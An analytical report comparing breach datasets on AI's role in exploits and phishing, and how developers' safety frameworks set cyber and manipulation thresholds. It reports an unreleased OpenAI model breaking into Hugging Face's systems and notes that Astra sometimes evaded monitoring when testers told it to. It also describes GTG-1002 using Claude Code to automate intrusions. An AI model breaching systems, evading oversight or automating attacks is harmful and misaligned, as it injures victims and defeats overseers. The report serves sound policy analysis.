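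A change in data collection might have contributed to the rise in the recorded share of breaches that involve exploits. Verizon added contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large, public extortion and espionage campaigns. Attackers in these campaigns often use one flaw against hundreds of organisations, so better coverage of them would probably raise the recorded share even if the actual share had stayed the same. Verizon's report doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

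### Patching fell behind

Slow patching is another possible explanation that doesn't depend on AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

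The median organisation also had more of these flaws on its systems, up from 11 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Another dataset in the report counts each flaw on each machine separately, and that total rose from 296 million to 527 million. Defenders fixed 63.7 million of these before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. But the share they fixed that early fell from 17% to 12%, because the total grew faster.

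Four weeks after detection, 35% of the cases in this dataset were still open, compared with 27% in 2024. Every year, 60% to 70% are still open after the first week. An attacker who has a working exploit within days of a patch will therefore find most machines exposed, whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. If AI makes such early exploits more common, as the NCSC expects, slow patching will increase the damage.

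In 2025, however, attackers still made heavy use of old flaws. Verizon looked at 991 catalogued vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in the previous 12 months. Nearly half were attacked almost every day, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024. Attackers don't need a frontier model to exploit a flaw that has been public for two years or more.

### Phone calls and text messages

The claim that deception by phone works 40% better than deception by email also comes from Verizon's report. It is based on simulated attacks that companies use to test their staff. In the median email campaign, 1.4% of recipients fell for the message, compared with about 2% in the median campaign by voice call or text message. The difference is only 0.6 percentage points, and Verizon points out that the phone sample is small, with 35 campaigns compared with 8,395 for email. The comparison also doesn't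 separate AI-generated calls and messages from human ones, so it can't show that cloned voices caused the difference.

The breach data give firmer evidence that attackers are using channels other than email. They did so for at least part of the attack in 41% of social engineering breaches. Several high-profile ransomware attacks began with pretexting, and callers often posed as the IT help desk or as an employee who needed a new password, much as Twitter's attackers did in 2020.

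AI could save attackers the most labor in conversations with their targets, so a growing share for pretexting would be an early sign of AI's influence. These records showed no such growth by October 2025.

### Why other companies rank the routes differently

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers the same 12 months but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The British security company traced 67% of its 661 cases to compromised identity and 16% to exploited vulnerabilities.

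| How the attack began | Verizon | Sophos |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 16.0% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6.4% |
| Pretexting | 6% | Not listed separately |
| Credentials | 13% | 42.1%, origin unknown |
| Guessing passwords | Not listed separately | 15.6% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "identity". Sophos uses it for phishing, password guessing, stolen login tokens and any other case in which the attacker logged in as someone else. Adding up Verizon's figures for credentials, phishing and pretexting in roughly the same way gives 35%, which also puts identity ahead of exploits. Both datasets show code letting in more attackers than deception does. In the cases Sophos could explain, the figures were 16% for exploits and 6% for phishing.

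The 42% in the table could reverse that order. Sophos uses this category when it knows an attacker had valid credentials but not where they came from, often because the victim kept too few logs. Deception would account for about 6% of cases if none of those credentials came from phishing and about 48% if all of them did, so the Sophos data don't show which route is more common.

The two companies also see different victims. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of Sophos's cases, and 69% came from customers whose networks Sophos already monitored. Sophos had also started selling investigations by the hour, and most of the extra work involved hijacked Microsoft 365 accounts. If Sophos staff lock such an account before the intruder takes any data, the case counts in the Sophos figures but isn't a breach by Verizon's definition.

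Broader definitions produce even higher numbers. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the company's investigations. That would include attacks that started with an exploit and only later used a badly protected account. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it.

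Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, reports on its cases every quarter, and its figures differ mainly in the period they cover. The figures in the table come from *IR Trends Q2 2025* (2025), *IR Trends Q3 2025* (2025), *IR Trends Q4 2025* and *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026). Those for the first quarter of 2026 come from Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026).

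| Quarter | Most common way in | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Phishing | One third |
| Q3 2025 | Exploits of public-facing applications | Over 60% |
| Q4 2025 | Exploits of public-facing applications | Nearly 40% |
| Q1 2026 | Phishing | Over a third |
| Q2 2026 | Phishing | Over half |

Exploits rose from less than 10% of Cisco Talos's cases in the second quarter of 2025 to a peak of 62% in the next quarter, then fell to 18% by early 2026. Talos attributed most of the surge to a single wave of attacks on Microsoft SharePoint, which companies use to share documents. Help Net Security reported that Talos credited emergency patches and better detection for the later fall. Verizon's 12 months include the height of that wave but end before phishing became the leading method in Talos's cases again, which may partly explain why exploits ranked first in Verizon's data.

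The return of phishing isn't evidence of an AI effect either. Suppose that 30 of 100 cases begin with phishing and 60 with exploits. If the exploit cases then drop to 20 and nothing else changes, phishing's share rises from 30% to 50% even though the number of phishing cases stays the same. Cisco Talos did see attackers improve their methods in the second quarter of 2026, but it described new ways of getting past email filters and login checks rather than better writing.

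### How analysts try to isolate AI's part

To measure AI's effect on these figures, analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it. One approach is to project earlier trends and attribute any excess to AI. In Verizon's data, exploits had made up a growing share since the 2024 edition, so some of the latest rise would have been expected without AI. But projections don't account for unusual events. An analyst who projected the Talos figures from mid-2025 would have missed the SharePoint attacks and might have attributed an increase of more than 50 percentage points to AI.

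The timing of model releases is no more reliable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, at the start of the quarter in which phishing grew to more than half of Talos's cases. The model was known for its exploits, not for phishing, and Anthropic had restricted access to it, so the timing is far more likely to be a coincidence than a sign that the model led to more phishing. Companies also release new models so often that almost any change in crime will come soon after a release.

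Some attacks contain traces of AI. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) describes a phishing campaign against public bodies in which the attackers made a fake login page with Softr, an AI service for building web applications. It was the first time Talos had identified the AI tool behind part of a phishing campaign.

Clear evidence that attackers used AI is rare. Sophos believes that AI has greatly improved phishing emails, but says that nobody can reliably tell a careful human-written email from an AI-written one. In a year of casework, its responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. By contrast, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* reports a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks, led by deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware.

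ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM's study covered 602 organisations, so the two studies are similar in size. The gap between their results probably comes more from different standards of proof than from sample size. A count of verified cases will be too low when most AI use leaves no proof. A broader count depends on how people decide that an attack was "AI-driven", and a 56% increase may partly mean that they have become quicker to suspect AI.

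Even perfect detection of attackers' AI use would not show what they gain from it. In the previous edition of its report, Verizon found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, yet phishing's share of breaches hardly changed.

Comparing one group's attacks before and after it adopts AI comes closer to measuring any gain from AI. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports such a comparison by Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the email security company Proofpoint. The criminal group TA4903 used to send sophisticated emails impersonating US government bodies. After it adopted AI, the text of its emails often did not match the subject line or the attachment, and some messages were blank. Its fake websites also began to look alike, which made them easier to recognise.

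This comparison avoids comparing different criminals, but the group may have changed its staff, targets or how many emails it sends at the same time. Larson described the quality of the emails, not how many people fell for them. The group has kept using AI, which suggests that it benefits, perhaps by producing cheaper emails and more of them.

### What AI companies see

AI companies can see how attackers use their models, which breach investigators normally can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of these users had Claude help them develop malware, 84% used it to avoid detection, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement.

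Verizon worked with Anthropic on a set of 793 users that largely overlaps with the other report's, so the two reports are not independent evidence. The median user sought help with 15 attack techniques. Attackers were mostly using AI for well-established methods. Verizon counted the known hacking tools that used each technique and found a median of 55. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations involved a technique with one known tool or none.

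Of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploits. But phishing's share of actual breaches had been flat for years. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker attackers write competent English without making their emails more successful. That agrees with the experiment at TU Braunschweig, where generic emails written by AI got no more clicks than those written by humans. However, Verizon studies organisations, and says it can't tell whether AI has made fraud against individuals more successful.

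Between the first and second halves of the year, attackers' use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6%, while their use of it to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Anthropic describes this as a shift from getting into systems to working inside them. Over the same period, the share of users whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

That increase is hard to interpret because the risk score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The score adds points for the user's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. In Verizon's version of the data, fewer than 1% of users were in the high or critical tiers, so most of the movement must have been from low to medium.

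Selection bias is a bigger problem when comparing deception with code. The study includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Of these, 80% had used Claude Code, a programming tool. Malware is fairly easy to recognise there, whereas a fraudster who asks a chatbot to polish a friendly email looks like any other customer. Phishers may not need Claude, since small open-weight models worked well enough at TU Braunschweig. Anthropic's records therefore probably understate the use of AI for deception.

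The best-documented case of AI use by a state is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, run by a state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code to existing security-testing tools and had it carry out much of the operation, from scouting targets to exploiting systems and stealing data. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, it used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, but it stood out for how much it had automated. A capable state could presumably have done the same work with more people, so AI probably helped mainly by increasing the number of attacks the group could run.

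Criminals have automated parts of their work as well. Sophos (2026) describes one who had AI agents build and test malware. The agents produced nearly 80 components and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, and reduced weeks of work to days. The criminal later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. As an example of social engineering, Verizon mentions criminals in Brazil who used AI-generated Facebook events to lure elderly people into attacks that took over their phones. These cases show that attackers use AI in real crimes, but not that the attacks would have failed without it.

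### The sceptics' case

In the November 2026 Dublin talk that Coker reported, Larson dismissed as "marketing nonsense" the broader idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking. Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that doesn't run, or whose comments describe something quite different from what the code does. Larson also argued that flawless spelling can make a message less believable, because real colleagues make mistakes.

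Larson's main example on the software side was BlueMoon, an exploit first seen in August 2026 that combines three browser vulnerabilities. Attackers had language models write exploits from information published with the patches. These exploits often malfunctioned, and they caused so much unusual activity that defenders could easily spot them.

BlueMoon also supports the opposite view. An earlier Proofpoint post, which Coker links to, describes several state-aligned groups rapidly adopting the exploit, so they evidently thought it worth using despite its faults. This rapid adoption also fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast about known vulnerabilities.

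Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec accepts that the newest models are good at finding flaws and helping to exploit them. Elze argues in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026) that this is not why most organisations get hacked. Ransomware gangs rely on stolen passwords, phishing, exposed equipment, known vulnerabilities and networks that are easy to move through. They need only one way in, and most organisations already leave several open.

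The breach records mostly support this. Sophos could identify the exact vulnerability in 52 of its cases, and about two thirds of those involved the same flaw in SonicWall firewalls. The median time from a published warning or patch to the attack was 322 days, although the SonicWall cases probably dominate that figure. An AI that writes an exploit in hours instead of weeks makes little difference to an attack that comes almost a year after the warning or patch.

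But Elze is describing how large each risk is, which is separate from how much AI changes it. Elze does expect AI to have a real effect. It makes it quicker to work out which known flaws are worth exploiting, so every delay in patching becomes more dangerous. This includes flaws inside a network, which an attacker may reach after getting in by phishing. Elze expects software makers to adapt in time, as they did when they got rid of the browser plug-ins that criminals had exploited on a huge scale. Elze's view is close to the NCSC's.

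All these companies have something to sell. TrustedSec's customers pay it to find the ordinary weaknesses that Elze emphasises. Sophos sells the monitoring that its report credits with better outcomes, and Verizon sells the private mobile networks that its report recommends. Anthropic benefits if its models look powerful and its policing of them looks effective. Proofpoint says in a sales document (2026) that AI can automate 80–90% of an attack and has made email threats harder to identify. Larson's talk is difficult to reconcile with this document from her own employer, which if anything makes the talk more credible.

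The main weakness in Larson's evidence is that bad AI work is much easier to recognise than good AI work. Suppose criminals send 1,000 AI-written emails, 100 of them with obvious blunders, and an analyst can identify AI only by those blunders. The analyst will find only those 100 and conclude that all AI-written emails are bad. Successful emails are also less likely to reach a security company, because the people they fool don't report them.

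This argument has limits, because hidden successes should eventually show up as breaches. Criminals have had fluent language models since about 2023, yet by October 2025 phishing and pretexting together made up no larger a share of the breaches in Verizon's data than a year before. The number of such breaches could still have grown if other kinds grew equally fast. But if AI had made phishing several times more effective against organisations, some sign of it should probably have appeared by then.

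The same records are much weaker evidence about exploits, because models only became good at building them in 2026. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, its next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026, which includes almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. For most of that time, ordinary criminals could not use models that strong. The first breach statistics covering a full year in which criminals could use such models may not appear until 2028.

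## How developers and regulators set thresholds for the two risks

AI developers have to decide how to release a model before there are statistics on any breaches it contributes to. Most large developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that could make a model dangerous and the protections the company will add once a model has them. A threshold is the level of ability at which those protections become necessary. The frameworks have detailed thresholds for hacking, but those for deceiving people are mostly vague or missing.

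### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI applied the 15 April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* to its 2026 models. Under it, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for frontier AI to cause the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

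OpenAI tracks cybersecurity and sets two thresholds for it.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Safeguards before release and stronger security during development |
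| Critical | Without human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Tailored phishing emails at three cents each could well pass the net-new test, even though phishing is much older than AI, because the test includes harm that was previously impossible at the same scale, for the same cost or for the same attacker. Severity is the bigger obstacle. If each successful phishing email caused $136 in damage, the industry estimate that Heiding and colleagues used, it would take about 1.5 billion successes to cause $200 billion in damage. Even at $470,000 each, the size of the invoice fraud that SaferAI's researchers cited, it would take more than 400,000.

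OpenAI's framework includes deception as a possible step in a larger attack. OpenAI is studying "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. The definition includes successful social engineering where the attack requires it. An AI agent that tricked an employee to shut down a power grid would therefore fit the definition, but one that defrauded thousands of pensioners probably would not.

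The 2025 version also dropped persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-level solutions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under a headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI still banned using its products for political manipulation and investigated misuse, but improvements in persuasion would no longer trigger safeguards under the framework. The decision was mainly about political influence, and OpenAI's explanation did not mention phishing.

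### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers

Google DeepMind has thresholds for both cyberattacks and manipulation. It introduced the manipulation threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The manipulation threshold requires the same scale of harm from a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

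Neither definition mentions phishing. A phishing email could count as preparation for a cyber attack, but only if the attack was serious enough. The manipulation threshold covers changes that occur "over the course of interactions with the model", which fits a long romance scam much better than a single email. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

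Anthropic's thresholds have changed since the start of 2026. In January, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyber attacks. The examples were new zero-day exploits, complex malware and large intrusions that are hard to detect; they did not mention phishing or manipulation. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of the policy as in force since 8 July. The company says the policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses two updated thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

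Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and security professionals must apply to use them with fewer restrictions.

Of the six companies whose cyber thresholds the Frontier Model Forum listed as of January 2026, only Meta and Microsoft mentioned deceiving people. Microsoft rated help with low-level phishing "Medium", below zero-day exploits and complex malware, which it rated "High". Meta had a separate threshold for widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through "scaled long form fraud and scams". Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes rather than abilities, which may make it easier to include many small losses.

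### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public safety or fundamental rights. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties.

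The code names four risks that developers must assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating vulnerability discovery or making such attacks possible for less skilled people. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the code, that companies can adapt.

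Phishing could fall under either heading if it was part of a large attack or aimed at a senior official. Ordinary fraud is harder to fit under either. If small, older models can already write effective phishing emails, a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and so isn't systemic. That argument would be weaker for long conversations, in which leading models have outperformed expert persuaders.

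OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer applies the code. The company published it on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets EU and Californian requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document has three tiers for cyber offence, and the top two closely match High and Critical. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it describes mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference. OpenAI considers monitoring after release better than testing beforehand for many of these risks.

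The document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but those losses must come from a single incident. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover would have been large enough, while millions of separate frauds costing the same amount in total might not count.

### What followed the Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working exploits for them. OpenAI released the model two days later.

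Some of the delays in between happened because a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The possible Critical rating led to further measures, such as monitoring every internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

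OpenAI's framework called for a halt to work on Astra until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, OpenAI introduced stricter security requirements and let work continue where it met them, while many other tasks stayed paused. Less than four weeks after first announcing the possible rating, it decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, had foreseen this kind of problem in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

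The public version of Astra came with new restrictions. In tests that tried to get around its safeguards, it refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders. The company also monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever customers used it with tools, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade such monitoring when testers instructed it to.

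The later GPT-6.2 Astra also has a Critical rating, and AISI wrote in December that cyber range results supported the rating for both models. OpenAI has no equivalent rating for fraud. It reported that Astra handled requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the improvement came from general safety training, and a worse result would not have triggered the framework's safeguards.

### Whether to concentrate on exploits

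One argument for concentrating on exploits is their severity. A single flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations at once, as WannaCry and NotPetya showed, whereas a fraudster has to deceive each victim. For manipulation, Google DeepMind advises against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. However, it recommends the same level of security for both risks, because it expects automated defences to help against cyber attacks too.

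Frontier models have also made larger jumps in exploit development than in social engineering. Claude Mythos Preview produced about ninety times as many working Firefox exploits as its predecessor, but met only a few more criteria in the test of influence campaigns. Thresholds are most useful for abilities that can change this much between models, because past crime is a poor guide to what a new model makes possible.

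Measurement is the third reason. The Frontier Model Forum lists five tasks that may indicate a dangerous model: planning attacks, finding new zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking hardened targets autonomously. None of them requires the model to deceive anyone, although planning may include research on a target. Exploits are also easier to check automatically than social engineering.

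This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the Forum itself describes phishing simulations as one way to evaluate models, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in thousands of people. Developers lack a deception test cheap enough to repeat on every new model, but they could build one if their frameworks required it.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to making measurability a condition at all. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he criticises OpenAI for covering only specific, named dangers that meet all five criteria. A serious danger could therefore receive no safeguards because researchers haven't yet learned to measure it. He also thinks OpenAI treats persuasion as a "mundane and reversible" problem and doubts that it will stay that way. His concern is about much more persuasive future systems, so it only indirectly supports a threshold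 for today's phishing.

Meta's fraud threshold is the clearest support for the view that small crimes can add up to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to define cumulative uplift, in which many novices together upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as opposed to uplift that lets one attacker do great damage. Most thresholds are written for the second case. In the formula for expected harm, they depend mainly on the damage per success and much less on the number of attackers or attempts. AI seems to help phishing most by increasing those numbers.

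Such thresholds can also leave out harm to individuals. Losing a few thousand dollars can ruin a family, but it is far below a threshold set in billions. Consumer law, banks and a developer's ordinary usage rules may suit these cases better than a framework for catastrophic risk. Meta's threshold matters most if AI increases fraud faster than these other protections can respond.

### Whether restricting the newest model would reduce phishing

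Restricting the newest model would probably do little to reduce email phishing. The small models that wrote the emails at TU Braunschweig are already free to download, and nobody can withdraw them. Google DeepMind argues, though not about phishing specifically, that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few protections. By its reasoning, restrictions work well only when the whole industry adopts them.

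OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, although each company could still end up with weaker safeguards than it started with.

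The restrictions on Astra limited advanced cybersecurity work and weren't designed to stop phishing. The general public could still use the model to write fluent, personal messages. Because the model is trained not to help with fraud, it may refuse an openly criminal request, but a scammer can ask for a friendly email without explaining its purpose.

Restrictions might do more against scams that depend on long conversations, where leading models seem to have a larger advantage. Gressel and colleagues found that scam operations already use ChatGPT, so better detection of scammers' accounts could at least inconvenience them. Scammers could switch to open models, but those might be less persuasive or cost more to run. No experiment has measured how much a scam operation would lose by switching.

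Even a temporary restriction can help against exploits, because it gives developers time to fix flaws. Epoch AI estimates that they would gain about six or seven months. Organisations could use that time to introduce stronger login checks, which would limit the damage from stolen passwords. But the delay would not stop AI-written phishing emails from reaching their staff, because attackers already have models that can write them.
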